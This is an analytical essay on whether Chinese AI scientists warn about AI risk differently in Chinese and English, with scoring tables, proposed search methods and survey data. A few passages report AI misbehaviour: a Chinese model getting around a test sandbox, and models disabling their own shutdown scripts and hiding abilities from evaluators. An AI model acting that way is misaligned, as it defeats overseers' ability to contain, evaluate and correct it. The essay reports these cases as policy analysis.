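A stronger argument against deliberate softening is that the Chinese versions keep the demands that are awkward for China. The London signers say that delays are especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled afterwards. Chinese companies are among the leading makers of such models, and Xi called on countries to encourage open source that July. The Venice signers suggested that governments might one day use mechanisms built into AI chips to check whether developers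 are keeping their promises. The Chinese text keeps this too, although the idea is sensitive in China, where regulators questioned the American company Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden controls in its chips.

Few people will have read these texts to the end, however. The institute's Chinese introduction to the London statement mentions infrastructure, safeguards and risk assessment, but leaves out delayed release and the legal agreement. Tsinghua IIIS has an almost identical English summary that omits the same two points. The university therefore made the statement sound milder in both languages. The Chinese introduction is also unfortunately worded. It says attackers with limited skills 有望 (roughly "have every hope of") acquire some of the hacking methods of states within a year, using a phrase that usually introduces good news.

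The 2024 Science paper on extreme risks, which Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue helped to write, also appeared in both languages. Science published it on 20 May, and a week later Xue's school, Tsinghua SPPM, posted a Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). Anyone in China who looked could find a Chinese version of the strongest claims these scientists have signed. But far fewer people read a university website than People's Daily, so what the speakers say in the newspaper in their own words matters more.

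### Xue Lan: franker about danger at home, franker about China abroad

In Washington, Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively to deal with the threat from AI. Xue answered that they had been trying, but their efforts were "not enough and not very effective". He said these efforts were fragmented because the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than its rules, and rivalry divides the major AI countries.

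Sanders then asked what China was doing. Xue described agile governance and the rules for chatbots. He said the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there" but had supported AI's progress in a balanced way. He did not name any weaknesses. When Sanders asked about children, Xue added that governance always has to catch up with technology.

Three months later, in his People's Daily interview, he said that governance in general tends to lag, but he made no such admission about China. In Pekingnology's translation, he said few other countries had made declarations as ambitious as China's. He declined to comment further on the United States, but said there was little reason to expect more from it at present, which made China's leadership "all the more important". He had been more tactful in Washington, where he said it was inaccurate to call the two countries rivals in an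 AI race and that they should work together on safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

All this is unsurprising from a professor speaking first to an American senator and then to his own country's ruling party, but his comments about the danger are more surprising. He told People's Daily that loss of control was his greatest worry, yet none of his answers in Washington mentioned it, even though the event was about existential risk. He used the word "frightening" only once, about a future in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing.

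This is partly because Sanders asked Zeng about extinction and how AI might escape human control, but asked Xue about institutions. Xue's institute later attributed the stronger message to him too. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an English news report, says all four experts agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome, not distant science fiction.

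The same news report leaves out what Xue said about China's weaknesses and credits him with several proposals that are not in the transcript, such as shared systems for monitoring risk. A week later the Institute for AI International Governance published his answers in full, including the weaknesses, but the wording still differs from the recording. In Pekingnology's transcript Xue calls AI a change "that we must learn how to cope with", and in his institute's version people must "try our best to learn how to embrace" it. He may have written one and said the other. Both of the institute's texts are in English, so if someone did tidy up his remarks, they did it for foreign readers.

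The larger gap is between what Xue has backed abroad and what he recommends at home. He signed the Venice statement, under which independent experts might have to approve further training, and according to Zeng, he supported the ban on superintelligence. He mentioned neither when his interviewer at People's Daily asked whether a pause could work.

### Zeng Yi: the same argument with a different verb

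Zeng's two appearances were much more alike. Sanders asked him whether Hinton's 10–20% estimate of the chance of extinction and Yao's talk of existential risks were exaggerated. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out a catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. He gave the same warning in People's Daily, and in both places he hoped for a "super-altruistic" machine and feared a "super-evil" one.

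He also brought ideas he uses with Chinese audiences, such as the comparison between people and ants and the teachings of Wang Yangming. He added that his institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes, and that people already do something corresponding to each.

In Washington he also said that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI" may be impossible, so "possibly safe" in Guancha's report was almost certainly a mistranslation.

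The transcript also includes Zeng's reason, which is missing from the Chinese report. About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mathematical system that was complete (able to prove every true statement), consistent (free of contradictions) and decidable (with a method for settling any question). Gödel and Turing showed that this was impossible. Zeng concluded that people can maximise safety but never guarantee it.

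Zeng's conclusion is probably right in practice, but it doesn't follow from this mathematics. Turing's result means no single method can check every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with a proof in mind, and have done so for some small operating systems. The real obstacle to Yao's "Provably Safe AGI" is the difficulty of stating precisely what to prove, which Zeng could have argued without citing Gödel.

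Zeng asked for much more in Washington than he had in People's Daily. In January he told the newspaper that it would be better to slow down slightly. In Washington, explaining the superintelligence statement, he said "we should stop superintelligence", which amounts to a ban with no end date. Of all these comparisons, this comes closest to a scientist asking for less at home.

There are reasons not to make too much of the difference between what Zeng says at home and abroad. He told Sanders that he was not against powerful AI and that the problem was its current design. The interview in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, opened with a question about the superintelligence statement, so readers knew that some people wanted to stop development. In a Shanghai newspaper in 2023, Zeng had also supported a pause, but he chose a gentler word in the People's Daily in 2026.

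He did not criticise China in either place. In Washington he mentioned new rules from ten ministries that restrict chatbots from forming close, humanlike relationships with children, and called them very important. In People's Daily he praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

### Zhang Yaqin: a third or a tenth

Zhang's clearest inconsistency is between two positions he took at home. On 10–11 March 2024, he signed a statement in Beijing that asked AI developers and governments to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. On 24 March, he told the China Development Forum, also in Beijing, that developers should spend 10%.

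The two percentages may apply to different budgets, since his 10% was a share of all investment in large models. But the two rules would require the same spending only if that investment were more than three times the research budget.

Zhang has signed group statements that include the figure of a third, but the proposal he makes alone is for 10%. The difference does not depend on whether the audience is Chinese or foreign. His institute published the 2023 statement, which also included the one-third figure, in Chinese, and Yicai reported the 10% proposal in English. He may think a third is ideal and a tenth is achievable, or he may have signed a text he mostly agreed with without insisting on every number.

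His talks sound much the same in English and Chinese. He was as cheerful speaking English to young leaders in Beijing as he was speaking Chinese at Tsinghua two weeks later, and he spent a similarly small part of each talk on risk.

### Scoring the pairs

Scoring the versions makes it easier to see where they differ and requires a reader to apply the same rule to both. Each point below is scored from 0 to 3.

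| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of danger | None | Serious but limited harm | Loss of control or mass casualties | Threat to humanity's survival or future |
| Remedy demanded | None | Research, cooperation or general principles | Slower development or binding limits | A halt until AI is shown to be safe |
| Criticism of China | None | Unspecified weaknesses | A specific fault | A named person or company at fault |
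| Praise of the state | None | Approval of a policy or system | China leads the world | Praise of Xi or the party |

In the results, the first number is for the foreign or English version and the second for the version in Chinese.

| Pair | Severity | Remedy | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue: Washington, April 2026, and People's Daily, July 2026 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Zeng: Washington, April 2026, and People's Daily, January 2026 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
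| IDAIS London statement, April 2026: English and Chinese | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The scores are the same in eight of the 12 comparisons. None of the severity scores is lower at home than abroad, as we would expect if these scientists were hiding the danger from people at home, and Xue's is higher at home. He also praised the state far more at home and admitted to weaknesses only in Washington. Zeng's is the only remedy score that differs between home and abroad.

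Most of these gaps are so small that a slightly different reading of the texts could remove them. Xue would get a 2 for severity in Washington if the panel's shared conclusion counted as his own view. Zeng might get a 2 for his remedy there if a scorer gave more weight to his remark about wanting powerful AI with a better design. The only two-point gap is in Xue's praise, and it is the least surprising one because his interviewer at People's Daily kept asking him for praise.

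### How far three pairs can be trusted

Three pairs is a very small sample. If speakers were equally likely to be milder abroad or at home, all three pairs would still differ in the same direction one time in four. The pairs also aren't independent, because Xue and Zeng sat on the same panel and spoke to the same newspaper.

The timing also complicates the comparison. Xue spoke in Washington before Xi mentioned loss of control at WAIC, and Xue's People's Daily interview appeared afterward. He may have been franker in July because the phrase had become safer to use, or because the summer's incidents had worried him. The Washington panel was also livestreamed, while People's Daily edits its interviews, and readers can't tell what, if anything, its editors cut from Xue's or Zeng's answers.

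A different choice of pairs could easily have produced the opposite result, that Chinese scientists save their warnings for foreigners. On 18 July 2026, Yao spoke mostly about education at a public forum in the morning and kept his list of three risks for a closed meeting with foreign delegates that evening. These events make a poor comparison because they had different subjects and the evening audience included many Chinese experts. No two accounts show Yao answering similar questions for a Chinese public and a foreign one, so there is no good pair for him.

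Existing collections don't solve the problem. Anyone who used MIRI's memo as a sample would conclude that China is willing to cooperate, because MIRI was looking for signs of willingness. It would be as easy, and as misleading, to collect only the most reassuring statements by Chinese scientists.

A systematic search would fix the names before anyone looked at what those people had said. The IDAIS signers are a convenient starting point. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks which statements each participant signed, and 13 people from Chinese institutions signed the one in Beijing. Everyone on that list has publicly accepted that AI may be an existential risk. The search could then go as follows:

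1. Choose a period, such as March 2024 to the end of 2026, and a fixed list of Chinese and foreign outlets.
2. Search for each name together with the same terms in both languages, including 失控 and "loss of control", 生存风险 and "existential risk", and 超级智能 and "superintelligence".
3. Keep every speech, interview and article that meets the rules, including the dull ones, and record the searches that find nothing.
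4. Record the total number of each person's appearances as well, because a scientist who mentions extinction in one interview out of 50 is sending a different message from one who mentions it in half of them.
5. Translate everything into one language and remove the names, places and outlets, so that two scorers can grade each text without knowing where it came from.
6. Compare each person only with himself or herself, and where possible only with texts from the same few months.

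The fourth step matters because a search for alarming words will find only alarming texts. Zhang Yaqin would look like a pessimist if people read only the passages of his that contain 失控 ("loss of control"). The fifth step would be hard to do perfectly, because a scorer can guess where a text comes from if it praises Xi's foresight.

Even a careful search would miss some of the evidence. Chinese television programmes often have no public transcript, many talks survive only as short clips, and researchers can't find posts that censors have already deleted. To catch those posts, researchers would have to save pages on the day they appear. The IDAIS statements would be a good place to start because their English versions are on foreign websites, so researchers could quickly check whether anything was missing from the Chinese versions.

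## Conviction, policy advice or display for foreigners

Scientists who describe AI's dangers at least as strongly in Chinese as in English may believe what they say, but they may also be advising undecided officials or trying to make foreigners think well of China or of themselves. Conviction best explains how they describe the danger, and policy advice best explains the remedies they recommend. The desire for foreign approval explains some of the institutions around them better than it explains the scientists themselves.

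### What each explanation predicts

Chinese scientists who believe that AI could end humanity have reason to say so in Chinese, because Chinese companies build some of the most capable models. They also have few other ways to act on the belief. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a podcast whose host toured the country in July 2026, reports that China lacks the independent non-profit groups that started AI safety research in the West. The people who do such work in China are mostly in universities, and professors act through lectures, interviews and joint statements.

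The second explanation is that the warnings are policy advice. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts have considerable leeway to speak while the leadership has not settled on a view. Officials who are still deciding need someone to tell them which dangers are real, and ministries that already agree need a respected name to quote. An adviser in this position, frightened or not, has to raise problems that a government can act on and propose remedies it might accept.

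The third explanation is that the warnings are for show. China gets invitations to international meetings and customers for its models if foreigners believe it takes safety seriously, and a professor's warning commits the state to nothing as long as no law follows. The professor may benefit too. The same essay calls it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to join "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries".

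| Explanation | Language and venue | Timing | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Chinese as well as English, including events with no foreigners | Early, and continuing when attention moves on | Sometimes high |
| Policy advice | Chinese, in party newspapers and expert committees | Before officials decide | Low, because the state could accept the remedies |
| Display for China | English, at summits and in external media | Around diplomatic events | None |
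| Display for the speaker | Whichever language important people will hear | After the subject becomes fashionable | None, with some reward |

### Warnings that nobody translated

Most of the remarks collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English or to foreign media. The speakers were probably not trying to fool foreigners, because the people they mainly influenced were Chinese.

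This is a good argument, but the choice of speakers weakens it. The essay covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo partly because Western media had paid them less attention than others, so it is unsurprising that nobody had promoted their remarks abroad. Yao and Zeng are a harder test of the argument because they have reputations to keep up in other countries.

Yao made his bleakest known remark at the opening of WAIC in Shanghai in July 2024, when he said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him but does not say which language he used. The audience included foreign delegates, so the remark is consistent with display for foreigners as well as conviction. Wenhui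 Bao's one sentence about him the next day did not mention the remark.

Yao's college, which opened a centre for AI safety research in July 2026, offers better evidence. The host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch and later found no English-language coverage of it, only the university's announcement in Chinese. Speakers at the launch said they wanted to match similar centres in Berkeley and London and to bring in researchers from abroad, so they did care what foreigners thought. But if the university had opened the centre mainly to impress foreigners, it would presumably have publicised it to them.

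The timing of the warnings also suggests conviction, at least for the older speakers. Huang wrote about a "superbrain" for Chinese newspaper readers in 2015, and Zhang Bo said in 2022, before ChatGPT, that people had already lost control, so neither was following a fashion. The essay suggests that status-seeking is more likely when someone's interest is recent and insubstantial. Zhou's interest is newer but appears substantial, since his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous abilities.

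The weakest point in the case for conviction is that none of the four is known to have lost anything by warning about AI. Xi praised Yao in a letter months after Yao helped to found IDAIS, and Xue still advises the State Council. The four may well be sincere, but warnings that are safe to make are weak evidence of it.

According to the essay, savvy people in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. A scientist's silence about a pause is therefore poor evidence that he opposes one.

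Events in September 2026 provide a rough test of this caution. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reports that a foreign ministry spokesman issued a "sharp rebuke" on 14 September after Dario Amodei's essay on AI safety. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that the ministry dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". After that, anyone in China who asked for slower development risked sounding like Amodei. Zeng had recommended slowing down in January, but seven weeks after the rebuke he told an interviewer in Wuzhen that stronger safety is not meant to limit development. He may have had today's models in mind, but the caution would lead us to expect such a change.

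In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet CCTV's programme with Zeng the following month described only OpenAI's incidents in detail. The producers chose the incidents, so the omission is better evidence about Chinese television than about Zeng.

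### Advising a divided state

Chinese officials disagree about how much loss of control over AI matters. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that listed six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, giving the example of a fake video of a leader that spreads quickly and causes unrest. He called for stronger party leadership rather than slower development. The State Council wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee, who describes both the essay and the State Council's target, thinks the people who worry about the most advanced models have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

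Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-linked think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. A think tank trying to impress foreign safety researchers would not have published that ranking. It suggests a real disagreement about how urgent the risk is, and an expert who thought the ranking was wrong would have good reason to say so in *People's Daily*.

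The order of events also fits policy advice:

- **September 2021:** The expert committee that Xue chairs calls for AI to stay under human control. Sheehan notes that this was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's view.
- **March 2024:** Yao, Zeng, Zhang Yaqin and Xue sign the IDAIS red lines in Beijing, and the organisers present them to officials.
- **September 2024:** A safety framework, produced under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, says future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control.
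- **September 2025:** The second version adds a sudden leap in AI's intelligence to this scenario, and makes preventing loss of control a principle.
- **May 2026:** Guidelines on AI agents list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final decision.
- **July 2026:** Xi uses the phrase at WAIC.

The Straits Times describes the framework's first two versions and the guidelines on agents. The experts spoke first, but this doesn't prove officials listened to them, because both groups were reading the same news from American laboratories.

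The wording of the third version, published in September 2026, is slightly better evidence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists Xue's "agile governance" among its principles. Its preface raises the question of whether self-improving AI will develop beyond people's ability to predict and control it. Zheng Nanning had said nearly the same thing at WAIC a year earlier. Either match could be a coincidence, since official documents reuse stock expressions and Xue did not coin "agile governance".

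Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which discusses the framework's second version, says that academics were debating AI governance intensely but that much of the debate seemed to have little influence on policy. This suggests that the experts had limited success, but it doesn't cast doubt on their motives, because people often give advice that governments ignore.

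Policy advice is most convincing as an explanation for the remedies the four propose. At home, they mostly recommend measures the government could adopt without stopping any Chinese company, such as research budgets, audits and flexible rules, but they sign stricter demands as members of international groups. A scientist seeking influence would make this choice, but so would one who was terrified and thought a modest request was more likely to succeed.

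Ambition also played some part. In 2024 several groups appeared to be competing to become China's official AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites presented as belonging to a national one. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June and later led Beijing's institute. This doesn't show that the warnings were insincere, because someone who believed them would also have wanted the job.

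### An association that faces outward

CnAISDA, which won that contest, is the best evidence for the display explanation. After dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not test models. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at a summit in Paris, and its website was only in English.

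The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Its oddest member is a research centre under the industry ministry that has little background in AI and may have been included to represent development interests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers, names Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou among the leaders and calls Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, the main public spokesperson.

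The association's English name puts "Safety" before "Development", but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first. In the document it presented in Paris, the English version praises countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and the Chinese version adds the word for development (发展). However, both versions mention AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, so the warning was not only for foreign readers. Chinese state media also covered the launch extensively, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

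Singer and colleagues think the association's leaders have an "authentic concern" about advanced AI, but that the government probably supports the association mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. Both can easily be true, because a government that uses worried scientists to make a good impression abroad also gives them a chance to be heard at home.

The same distinction applies to Xiaomeng Lu's question of whether the leadership's new tone on safety is strategic or opportunistic. A wish to sell Chinese models abroad could explain why state media gave the scientists so much space in 2026, but not why Huang was writing about a superbrain in 2015, when China had no such models to sell.

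The timing of an appeal doesn't reliably show whether it is meant for display to foreigners. Xiao (2026) made her appeal in English, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, just before President Trump's visit to China that May. Both a propagandist and someone who really wanted the two governments to cooperate would have chosen that week.

Whether speakers ever say things that hurt Chinese interests is a better test of conviction. Fu Ying did not do so when she introduced CnAISDA in a Hong Kong newspaper. She disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about the dangers of open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. This view is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a country whose companies lead in such models. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the 2026 IDAIS statement, which says that delaying dangerous releases matters most for open-weight models.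 That position was less comfortable for them to take, so it is better evidence of belief.

### Whose definition of risk?

In a Tsinghua essay, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) suggests that everyone's warnings are partly strategic. Dong asks why rival countries keep competing when their scientists agree at conference after conference that AI may threaten human survival, and answers that defining the risk has itself become a competition. Nobody can measure the danger of AI as physicists can measure a bomb's, so whoever defines it gains influence over rules and markets.

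In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe prefers "trustworthy AI", which suits its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which implies that a few countries should not run it. Companies and professions also frame AI risk to suit their own roles, so economists warn about jobs and philosophers about morals.

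The four speakers fit this pattern well. Yao, a theorist, wants proofs, and Zeng, who models the brain, wants machines with empathy. Zhang Yaqin, who comes from business, proposes a budget, and Xue, who studies policy, proposes a way of making policy. Singer and colleagues report that Xue was also the lead drafter of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good, so he helped to write China's side of the contest. This doesn't show that any of them is insincere, since experts usually believe in the tools they have spent their careers on.

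The theory explains talk of existential risk less well. If such talk helps American companies, a Chinese scientist speaking for China's benefit should avoid it, yet Yao, Zeng and Xue have all signed statements that use it. It has since become more useful to China, because CCTV can now illustrate the danger with OpenAI's accidents.

Dong's argument can be applied to Dong's own essay. The essay first appeared in English in China Daily, and it recommends several competing models of governance instead of a single global framework, which would suit a government that does not want to follow American rules. Dong also accepts that a risk can be real even if people describe it in self-serving ways, so a speaker's motive is not enough to determine whether a warning is correct.

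### Whether action followed

If the warnings were only display, little should have happened after them. The record is mixed.

| Promise or warning | What followed |
|---|---|
| Three Chinese companies (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) join the international Seoul commitments, 2024–25 | None had published the promised safety framework by summer 2026 |
| 17 companies sign a Chinese version, December 2024 | 22 signed the July 2025 version, but DeepSeek was missing |
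| CAICT's safety benchmark includes models' "appeal for power" | Its results for early 2025 covered only hallucinations |
| First government safety framework, September 2024 | A draft plan for technical standards within four months |

The Seoul signatories promised to say in advance which risks would make them take protective measures. The host of The Cognitive Revolution guesses that Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job and would feel it was overstepping to publish their own. If he is right, their failure to publish is weak evidence that they don't care. But they presumably already thought this when they signed, which makes the signatures look like display.

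Western companies are also an imperfect comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five of them, all American or American-owned, with publishing or updating fuller frameworks. But it says they did so as legal deadlines approached, and that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

According to Lee, DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the models' safety, but it also means the testing is not for display.

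Professors don't control these companies, so the institutions the speakers run are a fairer test of their sincerity. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its risk framework and first results in July 2025, using testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Zeng's institute in Beijing appears to evaluate Chinese models too. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put Chinese output at nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in early 2024, and The Cognitive Revolution put it at 50 to 60 by mid-2026. Researchers may follow funding as well as conviction, but this much work suggests that the concern is not just for show.

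State testers have moved more slowly. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI pointed out a gap between what CAICT's benchmark covered and what it reported. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version that added frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Companies began to do more about safety in the autumn of 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. By December, Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. These steps came after Xi's speech and a summer of accidents, and years after the scientists' first warnings, so the scientists alone probably did not persuade the companies.

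*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concluded that the second version of the government's framework was mainly for domestic use. Officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later, and within ten days the standards committee was recruiting organisations to turn part of it into a formal standard. But the framework also had an official English translation, and its preface linked the project to China's diplomacy.

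China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that officials released the third version at the same annual event, in Jinan. The new version describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and hid their abilities from evaluators. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务). It came out on 14 September, the day the foreign ministry rebuked Amodei. The Chinese state thus accepted much of the scientists' account of the danger while rejecting the most drastic remedy.

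The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a law professor, said on *News 1+1* that regulators can still use it as a yardstick for companies (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Officials have been willing to hold back Chinese companies when they thought it necessary. In 2023 they kept chatbots off the market for about six months while they wrote rules that dealt mainly with political content. Holding back a model because it might escape control would be much stronger evidence of official conviction than any speech.

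## How Chinese audiences receive the warnings

By the autumn of 2026, anyone in China with a television could hear Zeng explain how an AI agent gets out of control. The effect of such a warning depends on how many people see it, whether they believe it, and whether believing it changes what they want or do. Most published evidence measures people's general feelings about AI, which don't show whether they have even heard the warnings.

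### How many people see them

Chinese readers can easily find warnings about AI. On 8 September 2026 the American news outlet Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. According to David Cowhig's translation blog, an official account of Guangming Online carried a Global Times report about it in Chinese on the morning of 10 September, with "doomsday warning" in the headline. On 14 September AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, wrote that the researchers' warnings had drawn attention in China. These reports don't show how many people there read the warnings.

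Duff estimates that two American essays probably reached over a million Chinese readers each, which is the closest available audience figure. No comparable estimate exists for Yao, Zeng, Zhang Yaqin or Xue. Sites such as Bilibili display view counts, but nobody seems to have published a total for these four speakers' talks and interviews, or a proper sample of the comments. The firm numbers are for in-person events, such as the 300 people who heard Jiang Xiaoyuan in 2017 and the 70 or so at Yao's closed meeting in 2026.

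Better view counts would help only a little, since a view of a short video may last a few seconds. Comments are even harder to use because few viewers write any, platforms delete some, and the owner of a public WeChat account can choose which ones other readers see. A researcher would have to save the comments repeatedly from the first hour and then read a random sample, because the most popular ones mainly show what other users enjoyed.

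In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) describes a personal blog post from September 2026 that went viral. Its author, Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model quickly. He expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He thought society might end up either with communism or with something like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control most resources. He cut short his description of communism because he worried the post would not get past the censors. Readers who replied presumably considered the censors too.

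### Whether people believe them

In a March 2024 poll by the Shanghai news site The Paper, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Over two-thirds of them were under 35. It is unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control" (失控), which is also an everyday word in Chinese, so some people may have been agreeing only that robots will have accidents.

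In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. Only 17% agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. Yet half thought that AI would eventually be more intelligent than people. At least a third of the students therefore expected AI to outsmart humanity but did not agree that it might threaten human existence, which is the view that Hinton's tiger cub argument is meant to counter.

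The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. Existential risk ranked much higher when Corvino and Li asked only about the dangers of AI. It came third overall, behind surveillance and misinformation, and got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance.

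Americans seem readier than the Chinese students to say that AI could cause human extinction. In a YouGov poll, 17% of American adults called it very likely and another 27% called it somewhat likely. But YouGov asked how likely extinction was, while the Chinese students were asked whether they agreed with a statement. Students at two elite universities are also a poor match for the adult population of another country.

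Tsinghua students were less likely than those at Peking University to think AI would surpass human intelligence, even though Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue all work at Tsinghua and had signed the IDAIS red lines only a month before the survey. The students may have heard the warnings and rejected them, or never heard them. The survey did not cover which scientists they had listened to. Tsinghua also has a larger share of engineers, who may know more about what the models of early 2024 got wrong.

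Foreign journalists report broader disbelief. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times, Lily Kuo writes that doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up whoever was responsible. People who think the state can always do this have good reason not to fear a permanent loss of control. But officials would have to notice the problem in time, and the AI might already have copied itself to computers in other countries.

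A second reason for disbelief is suspicion of the people giving the warning. The Ukrainian news site ZN.ua's summary of the same report says that people in China may see apocalyptic warnings as a ploy to hold back Chinese technology. The foreign ministry encouraged this reading when it called talk of a slowdown "fearmongering". In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke adds that Beijing has a more immediate fear, that people will use AI to tear society apart. These reports suggest what people might think, but Thorbecke is writing about the government, and a journalist's "many" is not based on a sample.

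Liu's post shows that someone can distrust the people warning about AI without doubting the danger. He has no doubt that AI will become extremely powerful, but he wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it to everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Zeng, Yao and Xue might escape this suspicion because they are Chinese, unless their warnings sounded too much like Dario Amodei's.

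Zeng has described a different kind of disbelief. At the Sanders panel in Washington in April 2026, speaking English to a mainly American audience, he said he had once explained to a journalist that AI does not really have emotions. The journalist replied, in Zeng's words, "I just don't believe you." Pekingnology's transcript does not identify the journalist or their country.

Zeng blamed companies for wanting people to believe that today's AI truly understands them. He said this misperception could itself bring catastrophe, even without superintelligence, because people would trust a system that doesn't understand what they mean by love. This is only one anecdote, told by the expert whom the journalist doubted, but it points to a difficulty for anyone who relies on the prestige of academicians, because a person may hear a scientist on television once a year and talk to a sympathetic chatbot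 every evening.

### Whether belief changes what people want

In two surveys, about a third of Chinese respondents supported a pause. In 2023 the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng leads, asked about the open letter he had signed. It found that 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause in all research on large models. A year later, 35% of the students surveyed by Corvino and Li agreed with a worldwide pause of at least six months, and 43% disagreed. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause.

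Regulation was far more popular. In the 2023 survey, 91% wanted to require an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Among the students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% thought it would be safe either way.

These preferences are close to what the four scientists recommend at home, mostly rules, research and international cooperation. The scientists may have persuaded people, they may have chosen remedies they knew would be welcome, or both groups may have been repeating the government's position. The figure for regulation is especially hard to interpret because nobody has published how many Chinese respondents would want the government to regulate other things, such as bicycles or fireworks. American adults,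 who are much more pessimistic about AI, support regulating it at similar rates, 70% in one poll and 82% in another.

Testing whether warnings change attitudes would require surveying people before and after they hear one. The closest substitute is the change in poll results over time. In 2022 a survey by Ipsos, an international polling company, found that 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the figure was above 85%. If the questions were the same, optimism grew during the years when warnings became common. This does not show that the warnings failed, since people can expect great benefits from AI and still want better safeguards.

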